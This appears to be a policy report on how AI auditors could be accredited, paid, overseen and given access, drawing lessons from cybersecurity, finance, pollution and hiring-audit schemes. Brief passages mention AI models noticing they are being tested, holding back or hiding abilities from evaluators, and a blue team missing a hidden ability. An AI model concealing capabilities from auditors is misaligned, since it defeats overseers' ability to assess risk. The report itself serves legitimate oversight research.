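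Over half of the more than 1,100 responses to the department's review supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026), but they came from contractors who would have had to pay for the assessments. Arrington, a former chief information officer of the department, argues in *CMMC Works. Now let’s sharpen it* (2026) that this is the wrong moment to loosen the standard. The Cyber AB defends its market-based model as "the converse of bureaucracy" but accepts that the programme needs less duplicate paperwork. The department's current chief information officer wants to rely less on assessments that capture a single moment. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that the department's task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps by late October.

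None of these arguments is based on a comparison of break-ins at certified and uncertified contractors. There may never be one, because so few companies were certified. One executive told ExecutiveGov that about 1 percent of the companies that needed Level 2 had it. CMMC is therefore weak evidence about whether outside assessment improves security, but much better evidence that a deadline may not hold if it is set without considering the supply of assessors.

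### How other schemes approve penetration testers

Britain approves penetration-testing firms on a smaller scale. The National Cyber Security Centre, a government agency, runs a scheme called CHECK for firms that test government systems and critical infrastructure. An approved firm needs a qualified team leader who has passed a practical exam, and a team leader must run each test. CREST, a non-profit industry body, approves firms for a wider market after reviewing their testing methods, staff vetting, handling of client data and complaints process. It also examines individual testers, and some of its exams count towards CHECK.

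CHECK connects the firm, the person and the job more tightly than CMMC did, because the government names the people who may lead tests and requires one of them on each one. The government is also a major customer, so it has a direct interest in whether the testers are competent.

For banks and other financial companies, the EU sets conditions that testers must meet instead of keeping a central list of approved firms. Under its Digital Operational Resilience Act, companies that supervisors select must have testers imitate real attackers against their live systems at least every three years. The testers need a good reputation, relevant expertise and insurance, and they must either hold a certificate from an accreditation body in a member state or follow a formal code of conduct. Detailed rules from 2025 add that an outside team must have a manager with five years' experience, at least two more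 testers with two years each, and five references from earlier work. The company checks that the testers meet these conditions, while a public authority oversees the test and confirms afterwards that it met the rules.

The EU's approach avoids the cost of an accreditor, and references at least concern work the firm has done, although firms choose which clients to name. But it works only if the buyer wants a good test or a supervisor can recognize a bad one. An AI developer choosing its own auditor may prefer a lenient one, so the approach would be risky for AI without an active supervisor.

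### Accreditation and an overseer for AI auditors

Brundage and colleagues offer the most detailed plan for approving AI auditors. They propose a basic accreditation for individuals that covers AI systems, audit methods and ethics. Auditors could then add endorsements in specialties such as capability evaluation, information security or biosecurity. An organization could earn accreditation through its credentialed staff and its quality management system. Governments might require that accreditation when they buy audits.

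People without accreditation could still do limited work, such as technical analysis. CMMC similarly lets its 1,339 certified professionals, who rank below full assessors, join a team if a certified assessor makes the final decisions. Brundage and colleagues also want to train academics as auditors, since many graduate students and professors already have the technical skills.

In this plan, a lead auditor takes responsibility for the whole audit, including subcontractors' work. A firm could abuse this by hiring a respected lead as a front for someone else's work. Brundage and colleagues suggest requiring signatures partly for that reason, and they cite research in which signing improved the results of financial audits.

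Accrediting firms on their staff's credentials and their quality systems would repeat CMMC's main weakness, which is judging firms by inputs rather than by the audits they produce. A firm could have certified staff and a detailed quality manual and still miss that the developer tested the wrong model. The more valuable part of the plan is an overseer that examines finished audits.

Brundage and colleagues want AI to have a non-profit counterpart to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The PCAOB inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the United States, and it can fine them or bar them from the work. The AI body would write standards, subject to government approval, and could withdraw accreditation. It could also pay more than government salaries. To make it harder for one government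 or the industry to capture the body, several governments would appoint and remove its board members, many of whom would come from outside the AI and auditing industries.

One method would be to have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. If the second auditor found that the hypothetical developer's test results came from an older model, the overseer would know that the first audit had missed something important. The overseer would also learn how often two auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence, which CMMC's managers apparently didn't know until the Inspector General's staff watched three assessments. Both auditors can miss the same fault, so overseers would still need some exercises with planted faults.

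Evidence from accounting suggests that inspections help. In a 2016 paper, Phillip Lamoreaux compared foreign auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect with those whose governments kept its inspectors out. The auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might not survive, and they reported a larger number of serious weaknesses in clients' controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulated earnings. Countries that admit inspectors may differ in other ways, but this evidence is stronger than any that exists for the effect of accrediting firms.

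An overseer with these powers would need legislation and could take years to set up. In the meantime, Brundage and colleagues want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for independent, published reviews of audit quality, including how often auditors agree. A reviewer without legal powers would depend on developers for access, so it could probably examine only the audits that developers chose to share.

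### Certifying AI management systems

A working system of approval already exists for one narrow kind of AI audit. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, describes an AI management system, meaning the policies and processes an organization uses to govern its AI. Companies can hire a certification firm to audit them against this standard. A second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, covers the certification firms and sets requirements for auditors' skills, independence, confidentiality and methods, according to ICAEW's *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems* (2025).

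In Britain, UKAS accredits the certification firms. In September 2025, seven firms were close to accreditation and another 12 were going through the process. BSI (2025) announced on 17 November that it was the first to be accredited. Manufacturing Chemist's *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation* (2026) reported a second British approval, ISOQAR's, in March, and LRQA has announced its own. UKAS also accredits the certification body PECB to certify individual lead auditors for this standard.

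The UKAS process includes witnessed assessments, in which UKAS staff watch a certification firm audit a real client. In 2025, UKAS was conducting them in Britain, the United States, China and India. An observer can see who does the work and whether they ask sensible questions. Firms may send their best people when they know UKAS is watching, so UKAS should also review a random selection of finished audits.

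This chain is limited by what it certifies. Esther Mallowah, ICAEW's head of technology policy, warns that ISO/IEC 42006 is not a standard for AI audits in general. A certificate could show that the hypothetical developer has a process for deciding whether to postpone a release, but not whether the developer followed it under commercial pressure or whether the model can break into a company network. A regulator could not rely on the certificate as proof of either, even if the chain were well run.

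### What Illinois and the EU require of auditors and evaluators

Neither Illinois nor the EU relies on an accreditor. Illinois's SB 315 requires "demonstrated competence" but doesn't specify whether the firm, the lead auditor or the whole team must have it, or to whom they must demonstrate it. If nobody defines the term before 2028, each developer will in effect decide whether its own auditor is competent.

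Developers can voluntarily use the EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who follow it should generally bring in outside evaluators to test models for severe risks, as well as doing their own tests. The outside evaluators need significant expertise in the risk they are testing for, technical skill and experience in evaluating models. They must also have suitable information security and agree to protect commercial secrets.

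The code is more specific than the Illinois law about how someone might prove expertise. For evaluation teams, its examples include a doctorate or equivalent research experience, having designed a widely used evaluation, and three years of relevant work. The evaluation is probably the best evidence, because other people can inspect it. None of the three requires anyone to watch the candidate evaluate a model.

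It also allows for a shortage of evaluators. A developer can go ahead without one if an early search fails, for example after a public call lasting 20 working days, but must then account for the added uncertainty when it judges the risk. This exception is more realistic than a deadline that nobody can meet. But it could become a loophole if a developer offers terms that no competent evaluator would accept, so the Commission should ask who applied and why the developer turned them down.

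The table compares how each arrangement would deal with the problems found in CMMC.

| Problem in CMMC | Brundage and colleagues' plan | ISO/IEC 42006 with UKAS | Illinois SB 315 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No signed code of conduct on file | Preventable, if the overseer inspects firms' files | Probably prevented, since UKAS reviews the firm's records | Not prevented | Covers only the protection of secrets |
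| Reviewer's certificate not verified | Preventable, in the same way | Probably prevented | Not prevented | Not prevented |
| Staff verified by email address | Preventable, if inspectors ask who did the work | Mostly prevented by witnessed assessments | Partly, because a named lead must sign | Not prevented |
| Nobody checking the accreditor | Partly prevented, since governments approve the standards and appoint the board | Partly prevented, since foreign accreditors review UKAS | No accreditor | No accreditor |
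| Checkers disagreeing about a requirement | Revealed by repeating audits | Sometimes revealed by witnessed assessments | Not revealed | Not revealed |
| Too few assessors | Eased by limited roles and by training academics | Not addressed | Not addressed | Eased by the exception |
| Outdated standard | Partly prevented, if the overseer updates its standards quickly | Possible again, since international standards change slowly | Mostly avoided, since the developer's own framework is the standard | Possible, though the code can be revised |

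UKAS's methods would prevent more of the paperwork lapses than anything in the Illinois law. The overseer proposed by Brundage and colleagues would do the most to reveal poor audits, but it doesn't exist yet. The Illinois law avoids an outdated standard, but it also lets a developer write an undemanding framework and then pass an audit against it.

### A simpler chain for the first audits

AI auditing has far fewer clients than CMMC, so a different kind of approval makes sense. An accreditor, a separate certifier and a list of 12 requirements would be expensive for so few audits. Suppose it costs $200,000 a year to approve and supervise one firm. Spread over 290 CMMC assessments, that adds about $690 to each. If ten AI developers divided their yearly audits among five firms, approving and supervising all five would add $100,000 to each audit.

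Small numbers also allow closer supervision. Illinois could approve each audit team before it starts work, much as CHECK requires a named leader for every test. The state would confirm directly with each team member that they are working on the audit, check the lead's test result or earlier audits, and keep the signed code of conduct in its own files. It would also require a qualified reviewer from outside the team. Each year it could pay a second team to repeat the most important parts of two or three audits. The state would need either a few experts of its own, paid well enough to stay, or an agreement with a body that has them.

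Each firm should also pass a test as a team, which CMMC never required. The state could commission a mock developer with a set of models, company records and known faults, and have each firm examine it using the firm's normal staff and review process. If the lead notices the wrong model version but the reviewer removes the finding from the report, the firm would fail, even if its staff are certified. If the number of audits later grew from ten to several hundred, the state could no longer vet every team, and a separate accreditor would be worth its cost.

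## Guarding against checkbox compliance

*Checkbox compliance* means meeting the letter of a requirement without reducing the risk behind it. A firm can pass every check on its competence and still produce audits that reduce no risk when the people who write, buy and read the reports treat the report itself as the goal. This has long been a problem in cybersecurity, and it has also occurred under New York City's law on auditing hiring software, which has been in force since 2023.

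### How a requirement becomes a checkbox

A legislature wants the hypothetical developer's model to be safe, but nobody can see safety directly, and a serious failure might take years to appear. The legislature therefore asks for a proxy, such as a signed annual audit report. At first the proxy probably works fairly well, because a developer that has run no tests has little to show an auditor.

The developer then learns that tidying the test log reliably brings the report closer to completion, while looking for a new way past the safeguards may turn up nothing, or a problem that delays the release. So staff spend more of their time on the log, even if everyone is honest, and a good log becomes weaker evidence of good testing. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the New York law, cites research on schools and scientific publishing which also found that measurements become less reliable as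 people use them for decisions, especially close to a pass mark.

The certificate then creates false confidence. Suppose that 70 of every 100 developers have sound safeguards, and that an audit of their paperwork passes 95 percent of the sound developers and 85 percent of the others. Among those that pass, the share with sound safeguards is

(0.70 × 0.95) / (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.85) ≈ 0.72

The certificate should raise a customer's confidence only from 70 to 72 percent, but a customer who doesn't know the pass rates may take it as proof and stop asking questions. If the audit passed only 20 percent of unsound developers, an identical-looking certificate should raise confidence to 92 percent.

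### Hospitals that bought security

American hospitals are a good place to look for this pattern because federal law requires them to protect patient records and researchers can find out which security products they have adopted. In *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) followed more than 5,000 hospitals from 2005 to 2013, a period with 938 reported breaches. They counted up to ten security technologies at each hospital and found, contrary to their expectations, that hospitals with more of them had more breaches. In 2005, each additional technology was associated with about 40 percent higher odds of a breach.

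Angst and colleagues' explanation is that some hospitals adopt technology *symbolically*, which reassures regulators and the public but changes little in daily work, while others adopt it *substantively* and build it into their routines. Their statistical model sorted the hospitals into two groups. Breach risk levelled off after 2006 in the group they called substantive but kept climbing in the group they called symbolic. The gap in the yearly chance of a breach grew from 1.5 percentage points in 2006 to 9.2 in 2009 and 37.8 in 2013. Smaller, older and for-profit hospitals were more likely to be in the symbolic group, and teaching hospitals were less likely.

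That gap is weaker evidence than it looks. Nobody observed whether a hospital's staff actually used the products. The model formed the groups from the breach records, so one group was bound to have more breaches than the other, and "symbolic" is the researchers' interpretation of the difference. The coefficients also fit that interpretation poorly. By 2013, each additional technology multiplied the odds of a breach by

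e^(−0.12 + 8 × 0.06) ≈ 1.43 in the symbolic group

e^(0.38 + 8 × 0.02) ≈ 1.72 in the substantive group

The association worsened faster among symbolic adopters, but by the end an extra product looked no worse in their group than among substantive adopters. This suggests that unused products weren't the main problem. Chance could explain the upward trend in the substantive group, but even without that trend the multiplier there would be 1.46. Hospitals with more technology may notice more of their breaches, and Angst and colleagues suggest that they may also attract more hackers. The study shows fairly convincingly that a count of security products is a poor measure of security, but it doesn't establish why.

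*Meaningful Healthcare Security* (Kwon and Johnson, 2018) compares how data breaches changed at hospitals that formally declared compliance with a federal programme and at similar hospitals that didn't. The declaring hospitals attested that they had reached the first stage of "meaningful use" of electronic health records, which included protecting the data. They had fewer breaches by outsiders in the short term, but no further improvement the following year. Their accidental breaches by staff rose at first and fell later, perhaps because people needed time to learn the new systems. The study found no link between attestation and theft by insiders.

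Something evidently improved when hospitals attested, which counts against the most cynical view of compliance. But the improvement against outside attackers looks like the result of a single push to meet the standard. *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance* (Kwon and Johnson, 2013), an earlier study of 243 hospitals by the same researchers, also found that compliance did not affect security in organizations whose security operations were already mature. A regulator should therefore expect a compliance rule to improve security least at the most capable AI developers, unless it requires something they aren't already doing.

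### Payment cards and federal paperwork

Companies that handle payment cards have to meet a security standard called PCI DSS, and the largest hire an outside assessor every year. Some of the worst card thefts happened soon after a successful assessment. Heartland Payment Systems passed in April 2008 and disclosed in January 2009 that thieves had been inside its network. They had taken roughly 130 million card numbers. The retailer Target passed in September 2013, and within about three months attackers had stolen 40 million card numbers.

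After the Heartland theft, Visa responded that no company had yet been found compliant at the time of its breach. Verizon, which investigates card thefts and also sells compliance assessments, said the same in 2015 about ten years of its own cases. It also reported that only 28.6 percent of the companies it checked were still fully compliant less than a year after passing.

If compliance made no difference, roughly 29 percent of the companies with breaches should have been compliant at the time, but Verizon found none. The standard may work when companies keep to it, or investigators who know a break-in happened may search until they find a broken rule, which is easy with a standard this long. Card companies also had a financial reason to find one, since a violation helped them shift the losses. To separate these explanations, investigators would have to examine companies without breaches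 just as thoroughly. Either way, the yearly certificate was a poor guide to a company's security six months later.

The US government had a similar problem under the Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002 (FISMA). Agencies had to assess their systems, and a senior official had to authorize each one, normally every three years. Critics complained for years that agencies were writing reports instead of fixing computers. In 2010 the State Department's chief information security officer, John Streufert, told Congress that the department had spent $133 million over six years on 95,000 pages of this documentation for about 150 major systems (which works out to about $1,400 a page).

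By then, Streufert's department had begun to scan its computers every few days and grade each embassy and office on its unfixed weaknesses. By the department's own measure, risk fell by about 90 percent in a year. The GAO later pointed out that the scans covered only Windows computers, so an embassy could earn an A while neglecting its network equipment. The grade was still a proxy, but a better one than the binder, because the usual way to raise it was to fix a computer. In 2014, Congress moved FISMA towards such continuous monitoring.

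Missing paperwork can still be informative. In late 2014 the inspector general of the Office of Personnel Management reported that 11 of the 21 systems due for authorization that year lacked it. The next year the office discovered that hackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people. The missing authorizations probably didn't cause the theft, but an agency that can't complete a routine assessment may well be neglecting harder work too. An AI regulator could reasonably treat a missing document as a warning while giving little credit for complete paperwork.

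### Basic controls that stop common attacks

The British government's Cyber Essentials scheme is the best argument for a short checklist. Since 2014 it has certified organizations that use five basic controls: firewalls, secure settings, prompt software updates, limits on user accounts, and protection against malicious software. An organization applies for the ordinary certificate by answering a questionnaire, and a certifier checks the answers. For Cyber Essentials Plus, a technician also tests the systems.

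There is good technical reason to expect the controls to work. Researchers at Lancaster University analysed 200 known vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit over the internet with widely available tools, and found that the controls would have blocked or weakened nearly all of the attacks in typical small-company networks. A software update fixes a vulnerability even if the company installed it only to get the certificate, so checkbox motives do less damage here.

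Evidence from real organizations is less direct. In the government's 2024 evaluation, about four in five users were confident that the scheme protected them against common attacks, but they had chosen to join it, and most could not know which attacks it had stopped. The government also cites insurance data showing that organizations with the controls made 92 percent fewer claims, but careful companies are more likely to get certified and would have made fewer claims anyway.

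Nobody has published a good estimate of how much of the 92 percent difference comes from this selection. For every 100 claims made by uncertified organizations, a similar number of certified organizations made 8. If the certified organizations were more careful and would have made only 25 claims even without the controls, the controls prevented 17 of them, or 68 percent. For selection to explain the whole difference, careful organizations would have to make claims less than a twelfth as often as the rest. That seems unlikely, although differences in size, industry or insurance cover could also contribute.

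A company that requires the certificate from all its partners largely removes the selection problem. The wealth manager St. James's Place required Cyber Essentials Plus from its partner businesses, about 2,800 in total, and reported roughly 80 percent fewer security incidents. The reduction can't be due to careful partners volunteering, but other security measures may have helped, and there was no comparison group.

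AI oversight has a few requirements of this kind, where doing the task reduces the risk whatever the motive. A checklist works well for limiting who may copy a model's weights, logging what its agents do, and running a library of known attacks before each release. It is much less useful for judging whether a new model can break into a company network, because following a standard list of steps won't show whether it can.

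### New York City's bias audits

New York's Local Law 144 was the first law to require audits of commercial hiring software. Since July 2023, employers that use automated tools to screen candidates have had to hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. The audit's main result is the *impact ratio*. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8. US employment regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination, but the New York law sets no minimum.

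*Null Compliance* reports that 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. Even among the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, only 14 had posted an audit.

The researchers could not tell how many of the others had broken the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, weighs the output more heavily than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether their use of a tool meets this test, so two companies with identical software can reach opposite answers. Of 26 employers that replied to the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. A missing audit could mean a violation, an exempt tool or no tool at all, a situation the researchers call "null compliance".

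Employers also had a reason not to publish bad results. The maximum fine was $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a low ratio could help someone bring a much larger discrimination claim. Only 9 of the 386 ratios in the published reports were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study, *Auditing Work* (2024), said that in their experience many hiring tools, perhaps most, score below 0.8. Several said they had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

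Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, later collected 44 reports containing 116 audits and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53 percent of the audits. That is much higher than the earlier figure, but most of the difference probably comes from counting audits instead of ratios. The 13 distinct reports in *Null Compliance* contained about 30 ratios each, and if every ratio had an independent 9-in-386 chance of being low, about half of such reports would contain at least one low ratio.

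The content of the audits was a more serious problem. About 16 percent of the reports used test data instead of records of real applicants, and in some of them the auditor generated candidates' scores with a random number function. Random scores favour no group, so the ratios will be close to 1 however biased the tool is. Other reports gave identical results for different employers that used the same vendor's products. The law lets employers pool their data, so this may have been legal, but a reader could not tell whether a report described the employer that posted it.

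Missing data could also change the conclusions. In 83 percent of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown. Suppose that a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, for a ratio of 0.9, and that it also rejects 50 applicants of unknown sex. If all 50 were women, the true ratio would be

(45 / 150) / (50 / 100) = 0.6

Gerchick and colleagues made this kind of worst-case calculation for the audits that reported how many applicants had missing data, and found that 70 percent of the ratios could be below 0.8. The share was 28 percent assuming the unknown applicants had the same mix of sex and race as the known ones. One auditor still gave "pass" verdicts to tools for which most applicants' data were missing, and the researchers found no published case of it failing anyone.

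Some of this was predictable from the rules. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules largely let the auditor decide how to access the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An auditor could therefore follow the law and still learn very little about the tool.

The city's enforcement did not make up for this. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarizes a December 2025 report by the state comptroller, who called enforcement "ineffective". The responsible agency had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The agency had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It relied on complaints to find other violations, but when the comptroller's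 staff called the city's hotline with test complaints, 75 percent of the calls never reached the agency.

The comptroller checked whether the postings followed the law, not whether the tools discriminated, so even perfect enforcement might have changed few hiring decisions. The agency agreed to most of the recommendations. It has since gained money, staff and a research division under a commissioner whose priorities include algorithmic decision-making, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). That should help with missing audits, but the city would also have to change what it accepts as an audit to prevent uninformative reports based on random numbers.

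### Warning signs a regulator can count

Simple counts would have revealed most of what went wrong in New York if somebody had collected the reports in one place. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that the enforcement agency run a public repository of reports in a standard format. They also recommend that it preserve old versions, because some employers had replaced last year's audit at the same web address. An AI regulator with such a repository could watch for the following signs.

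| Warning sign | What to count | Possible innocent explanation | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly everyone passes | Share of developers' claims that each audit firm supports | Developers fixed the problems during the audit | Make the report list problems fixed along the way, and re-examine a random sample of clean audits |
| Reports repeat each other | Share of sentences and figures that also appear in other clients' reports | Standard legal text, or a shared component | Make each finding cite the client's own records and exact model version |
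| Findings never change a decision | Share of serious findings that lead to a repair, a delay or a withdrawn claim | The developer had good reasons to disagree | Make a named executive answer each serious finding in writing, and have the next auditor check the answer |
| Few companies file reports | Reports received, compared with companies likely to be covered | Most companies are exempt | Make companies that claim an exemption file their reasons |
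| Key evidence is missing | Share of requested records or test results that the auditor did not get | The records never existed | Make the auditor show how far the gap could change the conclusion, and allow no opinion if it could reverse it |
| The regulator's own reviews find nothing | Problems its staff find, compared with an outside reviewer's count | The reports are sound | Have outsiders recheck a sample every year |

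A regulator needs enough cases before it can conclude much from a run of passes. If one client in ten deserves to fail, an honest firm has a 35 percent chance of passing all of its first ten clients (0.9^10), but only a 4 percent chance of passing all of its first 30. If five audit firms divide ten AI developers equally and audit each one yearly, a firm would need 15 years to complete 30 audits. Counting opinions on individual claims is much faster, because a firm with two clients gives 30 opinions in its first year if each audit covers 15 claims. A developer that is careless about one claim is probably careless about others, so 30 passing opinions are weaker evidence than passes for 30 separate clients, but they are enough to justify a closer look.

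Ordinary plagiarism software would catch most repeated text, provided that it also compares the figures. Two honest auditors may describe a method in the same words, but they are very unlikely to get the same 40 test results from different models. If they do, the regulator should ask for the raw records.

The count of decisions is the hardest to fake and the slowest to collect. Suppose auditors report 12 serious findings in a year and developers act on none of them. The findings may be wrong, or the developers may be ignoring them, and the executives' written answers would help the regulator tell which. If developers act on all 12, the regulator should check how serious they were, because an auditor who wants to keep a client can report small faults that are easy to fix.

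These counts are proxies too, and audit firms will adjust to them. A firm that knows the regulator distrusts perfect records can fail each client on one trivial claim. The regulator should therefore use the counts only to choose which audits to reopen. It should also reopen some audits at random, and penalize a firm only for what the second examination finds.

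## Setting auditors' pay, independence and access

When a regulator reopens an audit and finds a fault the auditor didn't report, it has to work out why. The auditor may have lacked the skill to find the fault, the developer may have withheld the records that would have revealed it, or the auditor may have found it and kept quiet to keep the client. A competency framework can improve auditors' skills, but the other two problems depend on what the developer lets the auditor see and on who chooses and pays her. The best evidence on how much these conditions matter comes from audits of polluting factories in India.

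### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required plants with a high potential for pollution to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures the pollution and reports to the state regulator. The rules on qualifications were more specific than any Illinois has written for AI. Members of each four-person team had to hold degrees in fields such as chemistry and environmental engineering, and the regulator recertified the team every two years. An audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its certification for a false report. But the plant chose and paid the auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites auditors and plants as saying that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. That was less than the cost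 of taking the readings, so some auditors probably never took them.

The researchers and the regulator randomly moved about half of 473 plants to a different system for two years. It had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, while other plants paid about 24,000 on average.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
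- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, 29 percent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of these readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Under the new system, the rate fell by 23 percentage points, to roughly 6 percent. The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants improved most.

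Differences in skill can't easily explain the improvement. Nine audit firms worked under both systems in the first year and 15 in the second, and the improvement remained when Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's work under the two systems. Every team had met the same technical standards, though a firm might still have sent a better team to the plants in the experiment.

Higher pay alone probably wouldn't have been enough. Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the work properly added about 26,000 rupees to an auditor's costs, while the new fee added only 21,000 to the auditor's income. An average auditor could therefore have made more money by taking the fee and inventing the readings, but the repeat measurements made that risky. The researchers introduced the changes together, so they can't separate their effects, although non-experimental evidence suggests the bonuses helped.

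Honest reports changed the plants' behaviour because the regulator could respond by closing a plant or having its electricity cut off. It kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. An honest audit under the White House accord might change less, because a company can ignore the accord without breaking the law.

### What training adds

The Gujarat experiment couldn't measure the value of skill because its auditors' qualifications hardly varied. They varied more in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), by Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill. It analyses nearly 17,000 audits that checked factories supplying international companies for breaches of codes on matters such as child labour and workplace safety. Better-trained and more experienced teams reported more violations. Teams reported fewer when the factory paid for its own audit or when one of the auditors had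 been there before.

The study was observational, so factories that paid for their own audits may have differed from the rest in other ways. Nobody repeated the inspections, so some of the additional violations that trained teams reported may have been false alarms. Still, the study is better evidence for training auditors than anything available on cybersecurity certificates, and it found that payment had an effect in the same direction as in the Gujarat experiment.

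How much skill matters relative to incentives probably depends on how hard the faults are to find. Measuring pollution follows a standard procedure, so almost any qualified team can get it right if it wants to. AI auditors who want the right answer can still fail to detect an ability that a model hides, as Taylor and colleagues' blue team did. Skill should therefore matter more in AI auditing than it did in the Gujarat pollution audits. But there is no reason to expect AI auditors to worry less about losing clients, and more training may only make them better at writing reports that avoid offending anyone.

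### What auditors can conclude at each level of access

An auditor with outside access can use the released model much as a customer does. This may be enough to disprove a developer's claim but is rarely enough to confirm one.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing a finished model is not enough. The worst failures may happen while the company is using the model internally, long before its release. Many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. The model may also notice that someone is testing it. Apollo tests models and would benefit from wider access, but the Hugging Face incident, a breach involving OpenAI's agents, is a recent example in its favor. The incident arose from problems much earlier in development than the final version.

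Access to a model's internals can include its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), versions saved during training, and the raw reasoning it writes before it answers. In the hidden-objectives experiment, only the team limited to querying the model failed. Companies have begun to share some of this material. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the nonprofit evaluator METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning, for the pilot described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

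Staff-like access adds internal documents, tools and conversations with employees, which can reveal differences between a company's public and private accounts. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what METR read in the private version. The central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied 1.97. The public statement may have been accurate, but it did not show how close to two the estimate was or how uncertain, and no test of the model would have revealed that.

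The table applies the three levels to the hypothetical developer's claims.

| Access | "The model can't break into a well-defended network" | "The safeguards hold" | "We would have postponed the release" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside only | One success disproves it, but failures may mean that the model held back | One working attack disproves it | No basis for an opinion |
| Model internals | The auditor can also look for signs of hidden ability, in the raw reasoning or by retraining the model | The auditor can also use the weights to search for attacks | Still no basis for an opinion |
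| Staff-like | The auditor can also check that the developer tested the released version and disclosed unfavourable results | The auditor can also check whether the developer fixed known weaknesses | The auditor can check who saw the results, and when |

Even auditors with staff-like access can miss things that nobody wrote down. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) reports that many developers treat documentation as optional because projects move so fast. A company could also deceive its auditors. Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four assurance levels, and the auditor can rule out serious deception only at the highest. They don't think the top two levels are feasible yet. They recommend the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, for advanced AI in general. They say the leading companies should soon move to the next level up, in which auditors see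 more confidential information and rely less on the company's claims.

Outside auditors currently get this access only if the developer agrees, but regulators may be able to require it. According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), draft EU rules specify that the European Commission's powers to evaluate models include access to weights, hosting infrastructure and everything a developer's own employees can see.

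### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic has gone furthest in opening its offices to outsiders. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced employee-like access for a team from METR. The six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the announcement, quotes the terms on publication. Anthropic can't veto a report, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, privileged legal advice and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

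An assessment that METR published three weeks later shows how much redactions can matter. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at around twice its earlier rate. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much broader right than the one it described in October.

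METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know that much of the evidence is missing but can't check the conclusion. A British parliamentary committee asked for the full report, and Anthropic refused on 4 December. In *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, argued that the information could speed up other AI developers, but accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied under the same title and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. That seems a reasonable compromise, since the committee could check the evidence without passing it to Anthropic's competitors.

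### Four assessors at OpenAI

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) and set its own priorities within it. Goodfire will study models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

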